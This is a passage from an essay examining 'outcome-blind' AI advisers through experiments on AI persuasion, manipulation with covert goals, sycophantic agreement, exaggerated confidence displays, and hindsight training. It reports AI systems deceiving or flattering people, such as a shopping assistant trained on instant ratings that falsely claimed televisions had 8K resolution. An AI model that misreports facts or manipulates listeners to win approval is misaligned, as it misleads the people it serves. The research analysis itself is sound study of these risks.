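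One solution Gorman and Armstrong suggest is to base the calculation on a random future event that the system's present decisions cannot affect. A counterfactual oracle has such an event, the random erasure of some answers so that nobody reads them, but a path-specific objective does not.

Another participant in the discussion defends the design with a different example. A site suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. They click a post about cats half the time. They click a first post about pandas only 40 per cent of the time, but reading it makes them so fond of pandas that they click every panda post after it. Five cat posts produce 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.063 + 0.031, or about 0.97 clicks on average, while five panda posts produce 0.4 × 5 = 2. The system holds the user's opinion fixed in its calculation, so its estimate for the panda posts is only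 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + 0.026 + 0.010, or 0.66 clicks, and it chooses cats. In this case, the design stops the system from gaining clicks by changing the user's opinion. But the same participant points out that if every available post changes opinions, users will be influenced whichever posts the system chooses.

### Habits copied from people who had aims

A language model can also influence people without any incentive to do so, because it learns to write by imitating people, many of whom were trying to persuade someone. A brochure writer who wants patients to choose surgery describes the odds in terms of survival, predicting that this will help persuade them. A model that imitates the brochure uses the same framing without predicting its effect.

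Suppose that a share *w* of the summaries in a model's training text comes from writers who wanted to promote surgery and always used the survival frame. The other writers used the four summaries equally often. A model that reproduces these proportions sends patients to surgery at a rate of

70*w* + 50(1 − *w*) = 50 + 20*w* per cent

At *w* = 0.6, 62 per cent of patients have surgery, compared with 50 per cent under an even draw. About 72 per cent choose correctly, compared with 74.4 per cent under an even draw. Among patients who should wait, 40 per cent have surgery instead of 26 per cent.

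This adviser is outcome-blind because the brochure writers, not the adviser, made the forecasts that shaped its habits. If clinics later found a more effective wording, writers would adopt it and a model retrained on their new brochures would learn it. An adviser could therefore keep up with advances in persuasion without predicting anyone's reaction.

The summaries would still favour one side if the patient's profile were hidden or if the adviser sent a single unselected reply. An overseer could correct this, but only by noticing the slant in summaries that are true and complete.

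It is hard to say how much of this influence real models have absorbed. The UK persuasion experiments don't settle the question because they used models instructed to persuade. A better test would use an adviser with no such instruction.

### A covert goal without instructions to manipulate

A large experiment from Google DeepMind superficially resembles such a test. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. They gave a rating from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the topic.

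Some people learned by talking to a model with a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked to a model that had a covert goal but no instructions to use such tactics, and the researchers told this model not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The rest turned over printed-style cards on a screen.

The model without manipulative instructions still had a side to promote, and the researchers had selected the cards to favour one side, so none of these groups had an adviser without an aim. The comparison shows how much more a model with a goal moves people when it is also given manipulative instructions, and how much more a conversation moves people than fixed text does.

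The table gives shares calculated from the published counts. A belief "flipped" if it crossed the midpoint to the side the model or the cards favoured. It "strengthened" if someone who already leaned that way, or was neutral, moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale.

| Outcome | One-sided cards | Covert goal only | Goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
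| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance, flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health, flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

On public policy, both models changed more beliefs than the cards did, and the models did not differ significantly from each other. In finance, both models did far better than the cards, and manipulative instructions made a detectable difference only for strengthened beliefs. The two models also had similar effects on behaviour. For example, 60 per cent of participants invested some of a bonus payment after talking to the model with only a goal, compared with 62 per cent after talking to the model with manipulative instructions and 52 per cent after reading the cards.

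The results differed on health, where the model with manipulative instructions flipped more beliefs than the cards did, but the model with only a goal strengthened significantly fewer than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on health topics may have made it less engaging, and participants did rate it more repetitive and less helpful on those topics. The cards may also have been unusually persuasive because they took the form of reviews from a focus group.

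The cards offer some evidence about blind advisers because they could not respond to the reader, and everyone assigned to the same side of a question saw the same ones. After reading them, 46 per cent of the people who had initially preferred the other supplement changed sides. Some might have changed their rating anyway, and we can't tell how many because every group received information. The result is consistent with the worry about brochures, since fixed text written with an aim can work without further forecasting.

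Akbulut and colleagues also had a language model count manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. These tactics appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the adviser was told to use them and in 8.8 per cent when it was given only the goal, yet the two versions changed beliefs about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while attacking an out-group and casting doubt on other sources were associated with more. Counting tactics is therefore a poor way to estimate how much an adviser changes people's beliefs.

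The only model with no side to promote was tested on simulated participants. It was told only to help them reach a decision, and it used one of the listed tactics in 1.9 per cent of its replies, compared with 22.3 per cent for a model with a covert goal. This suggests that obvious manipulation is rare when nobody gives the model a side to promote. But the list does not include choosing to describe an option by its survival rate rather than its death rate, and simulated participants have no beliefs, so any effect on belief could not be measured.

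### Neutral advisers and real beliefs

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested neutral advisers with real listeners. Their 1,035 participants in the US and the UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice on subjects such as careers, money, privacy, health or relationships. In some conditions, the model had a hidden aim that was either harmful, such as making the user dependent on it, or benign, such as encouraging support from friends. In the neutral conditions, its instructions were to give balanced pros and cons and not to push the user towards any decision. Each kind of adviser had one version that used the participant's profile and one that gave generic advice.

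Participants rated a relevant belief from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of five to ten turns.

| Adviser | Average shift, generic | Average shift, personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful hidden aim | 9.70 | 10.38 |
| Benign hidden aim | −2.77 | −0.36 |
| Neutral | 3.45 | −0.50 |

Overall, beliefs moved by 5.83 points when the model had a hidden aim and by 1.44 when it did not, which is a small difference by the usual standards. Only the harmful aims moved beliefs in the intended direction. Shen and colleagues suspect that people already held many of the benign beliefs and so had less room to move toward them.

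The personalised neutral adviser had an average effect statistically equivalent to zero. The generic neutral adviser's average shift of 3.45 points was significant on one test and narrowly missed significance on another, and the researchers could not establish that it was negligible. The adviser that knew less about the listener had the larger average effect, though a developer who withholds profiles would hope for the opposite. But the gap between the two is only about 1.7 times the standard error implied by their published spreads, so it may well be due to chance.

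Removing the hidden aim brought the average shift closer to zero but did not make individual beliefs any steadier. People still moved widely in both directions, with a standard deviation of 22.05 points, compared with 22.11 when the adviser had a hidden aim. One would expect this pattern from a random walk, but the study can't show that the conversations caused it. People often give a different number when they answer the same question twice, and no group rated its beliefs twice without talking to an adviser.

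A neutral instruction also does not guarantee outcome-blindness. In the personalised version, the model had information about the participant's beliefs and could in principle have kept its advice balanced by predicting their reaction and compensating for it.

### Advice about giving money away

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize to give to a malaria charity if they won. Before the final decision, some discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some had no advice. The model's instructions described the decision and included a request to stay on topic, but no preferred outcome. This experiment therefore comes closer than the other two to testing an adviser with no assigned aim, though nothing prevented the model from choosing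 its words by the listener's predicted reaction.

| Discussed the decision with | Average donation |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 |
| Another person | £28.30 |
| Nobody | £30.40 |

None of the differences was significant, but the evidence that AI advice has no effect is weak. The data were only 2.4 times as likely under no difference between AI advice and no advice as under the researchers' alternative hypothesis. The published test statistic implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about £10 less in donations to about £1 more, so the effect could still be large enough for a charity to notice.

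The model suggested an amount in 63.9 per cent of conversations, almost twice as often as the human advisers, although nobody had asked it to recommend anything. Its suggestions averaged £36.70, and those of the human advisers averaged £35.90. When the researchers asked the model directly for a decision, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but in conversation it adapted to what the participant was already considering.

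That may explain much of the null result. The model affirmed the participant's choice in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. An adviser that agrees with everyone will have little effect on the average decision, but it may leave people more attached to a choice they should reconsider. The design may also have reduced any effect, because participants with an adviser had to state a provisional amount first and may have wanted to stick to it. The group without an adviser went straight to the final decision.

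The human advisers in this study weren't assigned a preferred outcome either, and a third of them still named a figure. Some professions try to avoid this. Genetic counsellors, for example, have a long tradition of "non-directive" counselling, in which they explain a condition or a test and leave the decision to the client. Keeping to that ideal takes more than withholding a recommendation. A counsellor who describes the risks of a test before its benefits, or spends longer on one of them, could affect the client's decision without wishing to.

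### Whether it counts as manipulation

People disagree about whether influence without an aim can be manipulation. Some hold that a manipulator must have an aim or some other state of mind. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influencing a decision by "deliberately" circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, and they count failed attempts. Shen and colleagues similarly look for a gap between an adviser's stated intention and its hidden one.

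By a test of this kind, an adviser that is blind in every respect does not manipulate patients, however badly they choose. Nor would the adviser that imitates brochures. One could blame the brochure writers, but they never had this adviser or its patients in mind, and the developer may not have known that the training text contained their habits. Two in five of the patients who should wait would have surgery, and perhaps no one's aim would explain it.

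The philosopher Christian Tarsney judges by effect instead, asking whether people are led away from what they would choose under better conditions. On this view, outcome-blindness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an adviser to be acceptable. The imitating adviser can fail the test even though it has no aim, and the helpful adviser can pass while deliberately influencing patients.

An effect-based test needs a point of comparison. When each of the four summaries is equally likely to be shown, 26 per cent of the patients who should wait choose surgery. It would be odd to say that the random choice of summary manipulated all of them, because some would have chosen surgery after any summary, or with none. To say that a message led a patient away from the right choice, we need to know both what the patient would have done without it and what they would have chosen with full understanding.

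The law can consider both the technique used and the harm it causes. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the EU's AI Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, because it prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause significant harm or are likely to. They want developers to also test for manipulative behaviour, partly because developers can observe what a model writes before release, while harm to users mostly appears afterwards.

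Asking listeners whether they feel manipulated cannot reliably replace either test. In the donation experiment, Maier and colleagues found that the more an adviser agreed with and reassured people, the less manipulative they thought it was, with correlations of about −0.4 for both human and AI advisers.

The effect-based view seems more useful for protecting patients, because a fully blind adviser passes an aim-based test whatever effect its messages have. But the effect-based view is much harder to apply. The example stipulates the share of patients who choose rightly with each of the four summaries, whereas a real clinic would have to find out what its patients would choose if they fully understood their options.

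## What blindness costs in decision quality

An outcome-blind adviser can't steer listeners toward either bad choices or good ones. The resulting loss in decision quality is how well listeners decide with the best adviser that predicts their reactions, minus how well they decide with the best adviser that doesn't. Both advisers serve the listener, so the clinic's interest in selling operations doesn't affect the comparison.

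The best blind adviser depends on what its developer may know. A developer who tests every message on a sample of patients can fix the one that works best on average, while one who refuses to look at results has to use something like a lottery. In the patient example, the adviser that predicts reactions achieves 87.5 per cent, the best fixed message 82.5 and the lottery 74.4. A blind adviser therefore does 5 points worse with the best fixed message and about 13 points worse with the lottery. The 8-point difference between the two comes from knowing how people in general respond. Most experiments on allowing for reactions measure the value of this general knowledge, and few measure the value of predicting one person's reaction.

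### Why accurate advice can lead to poor decisions

If listeners always followed the adviser's recommendations, decision quality would equal the adviser's accuracy, and predicting reactions would add nothing. But people ignore good advice, follow bad advice and misjudge what a 70 per cent chance means. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a field experiment in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71 per cent of the time, which cut profitability by 5.8 per cent overall. Overriding raised profits on products with growing sales, where the tool had little history to learn from, but lowered them on products in decline.

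Giving people an accurate tool doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) describes a review of 53 articles that each measured people alone, an algorithm alone, and people using the algorithm. People using the algorithm did best in only 16. A later meta-analysis found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision-making tasks.

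In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. On their own, the language models identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases and the right course of action in about 56 per cent. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 35 per cent of cases and the right course of action in less than 45 per cent, which was no better than people using other sources of their choice.

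Better messages could at most close that gap, and would probably close only part of it. Some of the gap presumably arose because people left out symptoms, not because of how the model worded its reply. A blind adviser can follow a fixed rule to ask about missing symptoms. The experiment also didn't test an adviser that chose its words by predicted reactions, so it shows how much decision quality is lost between the model and the person, but not how much of that loss such an adviser would recover.

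### Advice that people follow only part of the time

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet model a person who follows the adviser with probability θ and otherwise does what they have always done. If π_alg is the adviser's recommended way of acting and π_base is the person's habit, the person's actual behaviour is

π_eff = θ π_alg + (1 − θ) π_base

Blindness doesn't hurt an adviser when there is only one decision to make. The expected result is a weighted average of the results of the recommended action and the listener's habitual one, where the weight θ is the probability that the listener follows the advice. Whatever θ is, the adviser does best by recommending the best action. Predicting adherence begins to matter when one decision affects a later one.

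Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest thinking of a new treatment that a physician isn't used to prescribing. In their example, the familiar treatment is worth 0.5. The new one is worth 0.55 if the physician also handles the next step as the adviser recommends, but it goes badly if the physician falls back on habit at that step. When the physician follows each recommendation with probability θ, the expected value of recommending the new treatment is

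0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95)

A physician who always follows the advice gets 0.55. One who follows it nine times in ten gets 0.455, which is worse than having no adviser, and one who follows it half the time gets 0.275. The new treatment is worth recommending only if adherence is above 95 per cent. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that ignoring partial adherence can cause an arbitrarily large loss at any adherence level between 0 and 1. They also change the example so that the physician's habit is right at the second step. Following the advice half the time then yields 0.775, which is better than always following either the habit or the advice.

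One proposed remedy is to optimise the recommendation for the behaviour that will result. At worst, the adviser calculates that a new treatment is better but recommends the familiar one because it predicts that the physician will mishandle the new one. This is steering by the definition used here, though the motive is hard to object to.

A blind adviser could avoid much of this loss. The danger of combining the new treatment with the old follow-up is a fact about the treatment, so a standard of completeness could require the adviser to warn about it and to recommend the new treatment and its own follow-up together. The developer could also build an average adherence figure into a fixed rule. This one number is useful because, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show, the same recommendation is best whether people depart from the advice at random or in the most damaging way, as long as they follow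 it at least a fraction θ of the time.

### Overstating confidence

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested an adviser that deliberately misreports how sure it is. Participants dated paintings, recognised cities, spotted sarcasm and guessed incomes from census data. They answered two-choice questions on a sliding scale, saw the advice as a marker on the same scale, and could then revise their answer. The advice was the average answer of an earlier group of people, standing in for an AI model.

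People made poor use of the advice. On paintings, they were right 63.7 per cent of the time alone and 75.5 per cent with advice, while the advice was right 90.1 per cent of the time. Across the tasks, participants changed their answer only about half the time.

Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a small neural network on these responses to predict how people would react to advice at each level of confidence, and then used it to find a better way of displaying confidence. Let *A* be the log-odds of the true confidence, so that a larger *A* means a surer adviser. For the answer it recommends, the adviser displays

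1 / (1 + e^−(α*A* + β))

With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the adviser's actual confidence. Changing these values alters the displayed confidence but never the recommended answer. Raising α scales up the confidence, and raising β adds a minimum, so that even a near guess looks fairly sure. For example, with α = 1 and β = 1, the display would show 80 per cent for an adviser that is 60 per cent sure.

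The researchers fitted α and β once and used the same values for everyone, without any information about the individual. The exaggerated display improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks in the US. With new participants in the UK, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities, or 5.2 overall.

The researchers changed only the stated confidence, so the gain came entirely from misreporting it. They agree that their adviser can mislead people and say the method isn't suitable for practical use. The gain also depends on the advice being better than the listener's own judgement, as it generally was here. When the advice is wrong, overstating confidence makes the mistake more persuasive, and the network predicted that people would be most likely to change their answer after advice that was confident and wrong. The experiment was also too short for people to adapt.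 Someone who discovers that "80 per cent sure" means 60 will start to discount it, and then won't be able to tell a real 80 from an inflated one.

*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) takes the more usual view that accurate confidence helps people decide when to trust an AI system. It also examines whether people can notice when the stated confidence is wrong. If they mostly can't, exaggeration will keep working for longer, which makes it more useful to a helpful adviser and more dangerous when anyone else uses it.

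An honest adviser might still recover some of the gain. Vodrahalli and colleagues told first-round participants that the advice was right about 80 per cent of the time on every task, but it was right 90 per cent of the time on paintings and 87.5 per cent on cities, the tasks where exaggeration helped most. If later participants received the same figure, part of the exaggeration only corrected an understatement. The adviser could have said instead that its advice on paintings is right nine times in ten, while people working alone are right less than two thirds of the time. This is true and relevant, and a standard of completeness could require it. Nobody seems to have tested how much of the 8.5 points it would produce.

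### Telling people what they don't already know

The hiring experiment by McLaughlin and Spiess is better evidence for a blind adviser, because its gains didn't depend on misreporting. Each of 1,083 participants decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants, some good and some bad. The participant saw the role each applicant wanted, and the algorithm saw only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineers were good, as were 60 per cent of the sales applicants and 40 per cent of the communications applicants. Either piece of information alone allowed correct decisions 76 per cent of the time.

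The researchers compared four algorithms with no advice:

| Algorithm | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 69.5% |
| Predictive | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Hire | 76.2% |
| Complementary | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Don't hire | 81.6% |
| Triage | Don't hire | No advice | Hire | Hire | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | Don't hire | No advice | Hire | Don't hire | 80.1% |

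The predictive algorithm gives the most accurate advice possible from personality type alone. It recommends hiring type E because most type E applicants are good. But that majority includes the engineers, whom participants already knew to hire. Most of the remaining type E applicants are bad. The complementary algorithm leaves the engineers out of the calculation, so it recommends against hiring type E.

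Someone who always followed the complementary algorithm would be right about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the predictive one. Yet people made better decisions with the complementary algorithm, because they generally overrode it for engineers and followed it for the rest. Changing the advice for one personality type in five improved decisions by 5.4 percentage points.

McLaughlin and Spiess designed the complementary algorithm by assuming how participants would react, but a developer could reach the same algorithm without that assumption, so this need not be a cost of blindness. The developer would only need to know that the listener can see the role and that every engineer is good, and then ask what personality type adds for the applicants about whom the listener is unsure. That is a question of relevance, which an admissible message must have anyway. Participants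 could also see an explanation of the algorithm and which recommendation went with each personality type, so "don't hire" didn't deceive them about type E.

Understanding the explanation seems to have mattered. Of the 961 participants who received advice, 376 got at least one question about their algorithm wrong. The benefits were clearer among those who answered every question correctly, while the results for the others were mostly too noisy to interpret. A perfectly rational participant would have done best with the complementary triage algorithm, but real participants did no better with it than with the simpler complementary version.

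In most real settings, the developer doesn't know exactly what the listener knows. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore propose a rule that learns from people's mistakes when they have no advice. If both kinds of error are equally costly, the rule works as follows for each type of case:

1. If more than half of the people who said no should have said yes, recommend yes.
2. If more than half of the people who said yes should have said no, recommend no.
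3. If neither holds, give no recommendation, and if both hold, recommend whichever corrects more.

This rule provably gives the best guaranteed improvement if people are at least as likely to follow advice when it corrects a mistake as when it creates one. It uses a record of what people do without advice to predict where they go wrong, but needs no forecast of how they respond to any particular message. The rule is therefore nearly outcome-blind, since its predictions don't affect the wording.

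The rule's caution means it would miss the change that helped most. Of the type E applicants whom unaided participants hired, 36 per cent were bad, well under half, and of those they rejected, 53 per cent were good. The rule would therefore recommend hiring type E, as the predictive algorithm did. Under the published formula, the rule recommends against type E only if the designer assumes that people about to make a mistake are more than about four times as likely to follow the advice as people who aren't. So the rest of the gain depends on an assumption about reactions, or on knowing what the listener already knows.

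### Saying nothing

Choosing a message includes choosing whether to say anything. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built a system that advises people only when the advice is likely to help them. In a large experiment, this improved decisions significantly more than fixed ways of advising. It also helped people learn and made them more responsive to the advice.

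*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) explains when an adviser should sometimes stay silent. If people accept advice exactly when it improves on their own judgement, and weighing it takes them no effort, the adviser should always speak. A system that tries to learn when to stay silent then does slightly worse, because with limited data it sometimes withholds advice that would have helped. If people judge advice badly, selective advising does better.

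The hiring experiment only weakly supports withholding advice. Withholding it on types B and C raised the share of correct decisions from 76.2 to 78.8 per cent when the researchers started from the predictive algorithm, but made no detectable difference when they started from the complementary algorithm.

An adviser can decide when to stay silent without predicting the listener's reaction. It could stay silent whenever its own confidence is below a fixed level, or let the listener answer first and speak only if it disagrees. It can use that first answer because the listener has stated it, just as it can use a request like "no tables, please." Noti and Chen's system also estimates whether advice will benefit this user on this decision. How much blindness reduces decision quality depends a good deal on how much this estimate improves on simply speaking when the adviser disagrees. Comparing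 the system with constant advice doesn't show how large that improvement is.

### Feedback after the consequences

These experiments adjust a recommendation or its timing. In *RLHS* ("reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation"), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead train the whole adviser on how the listener's decision turns out, which is the opposite of making it outcome-blind.

Their main example is a shopping assistant that can see a table of prices and features for three products. The customer can't see the table and has to ask. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution. In ordinary training, the customer rates the assistant at the end of the conversation, before finding out whether the television has 8K. In hindsight training, a language model first simulates what happens after the purchase, and the rating follows.

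The difference lies in whose beliefs determine the score. Leaving out the longer notation, an immediate rating measures

E[*U*], averaged over what the customer now believes about the products

and a hindsight rating measures

E[*U*], averaged over what the simulation predicts

where *U* is the benefit to the customer. The assistant's words shape the customer's beliefs, so it can raise the immediate rating by making the customer too optimistic. It can't affect the simulation this way if the developer leaves the conversation out of the simulation's prompt. Liang and colleagues point out that the protection holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, since the assistant gains nothing by distorting it.

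They trained small Llama models with another language model playing the customers, then tested two versions on 200 people across ten shopping scenarios. A purchase that failed the customer's requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
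|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the assistant trained on immediate ratings and the one trained with hindsight about equally until they learned what they had bought. On average, the assistant trained on immediate ratings left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. In one example, it falsely described two televisions as having 8K resolution, while the hindsight version correctly described none as having it. Hindsight training also improved scores on general tests of truthfulness, although the researchers had trained the model only on shopping.

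This is good evidence against training on instant approval, but much weaker evidence about how much blindness harms decisions, because neither assistant was blind. The comparison lacked an assistant whose overseer checks its answers against the product table and ignores what the customer buys. Such an assistant would not be rewarded for inventing an 8K television. Since the table contained everything the customer needed to choose well, this assistant would probably have provided most of the benefit.

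Hindsight training also rewards some false statements. Suppose an assistant exaggerates a product's quality to persuade a hesitant customer, and the product does meet the customer's requirement. The customer buys it, the simulation shows a suitable purchase, and the assistant gets a high rating. The training penalizes lies that lead to bad purchases but not those that lead to good ones. The results on truthfulness suggest that this wasn't a serious problem for these small models in this shop, but a more capable model would have more opportunities to find such cases.

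In the shop, the customer's requirement is also fixed before the conversation begins. But a patient deciding about surgery may still be working out what matters to them as they read. If the adviser influences those priorities, the patient's satisfaction a year later may show only that the influence lasted. Hindsight is most reliable when the adviser can't change the standard the listener will use to judge the outcome.

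### Offsetting another adviser

Listeners increasingly ask a chatbot for a second opinion. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) works out what an adviser should say if it can predict the chatbot's answer but doesn't know whether the listener will ask for it. In its model, the adviser gives a number, and the listener averages it with the chatbot's number and their own starting estimate.

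Let *g* be the number the adviser wants the listener to end up with, μ the listener's starting estimate and *o* the chatbot's number. Let *a* be the weight that the listener gives the adviser relative to the starting estimate, *t* the weight of the chatbot relative to those two combined, and *p* the probability that the listener consults it. The adviser's best number is

*g* + (*g* − μ)/*a* + Δ(*g* − *o*)

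where

Δ = (1 + 1/*a*) × *pt* / ((1 − *p*)(1 + *t*)² + *p*)

The second term makes the adviser exaggerate to cancel the listener's starting estimate, and the third makes it exaggerate away from the chatbot's answer. Suppose the true figure is 50, the listener's starting estimate is also 50, the chatbot's answer is 70, and the listener weights every source equally. Suppose also that half of all listeners consult the chatbot. Under the formula, the adviser then says about 44.

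| Adviser says | Listener without the chatbot | Listener with the chatbot | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (the truth) | 50 | 56.7 | 22.2 |
| 44 (the best offset) | 46.9 | 54.6 | 15.4 |

The false figure reduces the average error by almost a third, but it misleads people who trusted the adviser and asked nobody else. They would have been exactly right if the adviser had given the true figure.

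The offset may mislead the same people every time. Liu and Sinchaisri ran a forecasting game in which 69 participants could type a code to unlock a second AI's advice in ten of the rounds. Twenty never unlocked it and three always did. An offset based on the average rate of consultation would mislead those twenty in every round.

In another part of the game, both AI recommendations appeared automatically, and the researchers compared ordinary advice with advice that cancelled the other AI's error. The average error in the final forecasts was 24.9 with the cancelling advice and 30.3 without it. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was from 15.4 points better to 4.5 points worse, so the cancelling advice may not have helped. The researchers also calculated it from the true outcome, which a real adviser wouldn't have. Participants didn't know about the policy. If they had,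 they could have corrected for it, and the adviser would have had to exaggerate further to get the same effect.

An honest adviser that can predict the chatbot's number can more simply give its own figure and explain why common chatbots put it too high. This helps people who consult the chatbot and doesn't mislead those who don't. It would probably move listeners less reliably than an offset tuned to their habits, which is a real disadvantage of blindness. However, the offset formula works for any target. Liu and Sinchaisri allow *g* to be an institution's own objective, so a clinic could use the formula to cancel a chatbot's sound advice against surgery.

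### Choosing a rule by its results

Vodrahalli and colleagues displayed confidence the same way for everyone, and each hiring algorithm gave the same recommendation for every applicant of a given type. Neither adviser predicted anything about the individual listener. A blind adviser could therefore use either rule unchanged and still meet the formal condition, because changing its forecast of a listener's reaction would not change its message.

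The adviser does not predict its listener's reaction, but the researchers chose its rules for their effect on people. If the US participants whose responses trained the network had reacted better to modest advice, the researchers would have fitted a modest display. Companies also select chatbot versions by comparing them on users, and the GPT-4o update shows that this kind of selection can let a sycophantic model through.

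Choosing one of four summaries to send to all 10,000 patients involves less selection than ordinary steering, in which the adviser chooses separately for each patient. The single choice uses at most 2 bits in total, while separate choices could use up to 20,000 bits, enough to exploit whatever makes each patient persuadable. A single rule is also easy to publish and inspect. However, 2 bits are still enough for the clinic to pick the survival frame and send it to everyone.

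The difference shrinks as rules become more detailed. McLaughlin and Spiess describe a second method for designing advice, in which the developer tries several rules on randomly chosen cases and then, for each type of case, keeps the recommendation that led to the best outcomes. If "type of case" includes whether the patient is a number-reader or a word-reader, this method gives number-readers the table and word-readers the prose. The resulting rules give the same advice as the helpful adviser and achieve the same 87.5 per cent. With enough categories, a developer could reproduce any adviser that steers, including one that looks for private fears. To be usefully blind, a rule has to apply to broad groups, and the developer should fix those groups before seeing the results.

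The order in which the developer applies the tests also matters. Vodrahalli and colleagues searched directly for the display that produced the most accurate answers, and found a misleading one. A developer who first rejects every display that misstates the adviser's confidence, and only then compares results, can still choose between percentages, words and frequencies, or decide whether to show the adviser's past accuracy. The developer gives up whatever part of the 5.2 points only a misleading display can produce.

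Choosing the measure of success is a harder problem. A clinic could test the four summaries and keep the one with the highest surgery rate, or the one with the most right choices. The two procedures differ only in what they measure. I would not call either one blind, but a developer can reasonably permit the second as long as people other than the adviser run the trial and nobody counts how many patients chose each treatment.

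Finding out which choices were right is the hard part. McLaughlin and Spiess could count correct decisions because they invented the applicants, and Liang and colleagues could because they gave each shopper a requirement.

A clinic could copy them by inventing patients with stated priorities, such as one who would accept a shorter life to avoid a long recovery, and asking volunteers to choose on their behalf. The trial would need roughly 460 volunteers per summary to distinguish one that 82.5 per cent of readers use correctly from one that 75 per cent use correctly. The volunteers would not be ill or frightened, so the winning summary might work less well for real patients. But because the volunteers would have nothing at stake, the trial would also be unlikely to favour a summary that works by playing on fear.

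## Helping the listener understand without aiming at the choice

A clinic can check whether a patient has understood the options, even though it often can't find out which choice is right for them. It can ask the patient how many people in a hundred survive the operation, or what usually happens to those who wait. This suggests a compromise in which the adviser may predict and improve what the patient understands but must stay blind to what the patient decides.

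### Rewarding the quiz and ignoring the decision

The compromise splits the forecast *r* in two. Write *r*_c for the adviser's predictions of what the listener will understand after each message, and *r*_d for its predictions of what the listener will then want or decide. The adviser meets the weaker condition if

π(*m* | *x*, *r*_c, *r*_d) = π(*m* | *x*, *r*_c, *r*_d′)

for every message, every case and every pair of decision forecasts. A new forecast of comprehension may change the message, but a new forecast of the decision may not.

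The training score is *C*(*m*), the share of quiz questions that the listener is expected to answer correctly after reading *m*. A third party writes the questions. In the language of path-specific objectives, comprehension is a permitted path to the score and the decision is a blocked one. A tutor-like adviser could work as follows:

1. Physicians and former patients with no stake in the clinic's income write a large pool of questions, with answers, before the adviser drafts anything.
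2. The adviser asks what the patient already knows, gives the explanation that it expects to work best, and has the patient explain it back.
3. If the patient has misunderstood something, such as thinking that waiting means no treatment at all, the adviser tries another explanation.
4. The patient answers questions drawn at random from the pool, which the adviser has not seen.
5. The patient decides, and the clinic keeps the decision out of the training data.

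The adviser shouldn't see the questions because it could then drill the patient on the answers. A patient can memorise "five in a hundred" without understanding it, so some questions should make the patient use a fact, for example by asking what the odds mean for a friend with a weak heart.

In the patient example, suppose number-readers score highest on the quiz after reading the table, and word-readers after reading the prose. The adviser then sends each group the format on which it scored highest, and 87.5 per cent of patients make the right choice. This adviser does as well as the helpful adviser without predicting what anyone will choose.

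The decision can still influence the score indirectly. If frightened patients learn badly, training rewards the adviser for calming them, and calm patients may also be more willing to have an operation. Patients who already want surgery may remember its benefits better, so the adviser might raise quiz scores by making surgery attractive. Training the adviser on volunteers who have no operation to consider would probably weaken both effects, because they have less reason to fear or want surgery.

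### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems modelled on the human brain, considered and rejected an adviser with no stake in what people end up wanting. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he looks for a definition of manipulation precise enough to build into a system's motives. He argues that the everyday notion rests on a mistaken picture of free will. If Bob deceives Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the action back to Bob's will instead of Ahmed's, as though a will had no causes. Whether we call influence "counsel" or "manipulation" also tends to depend on whether we like it.

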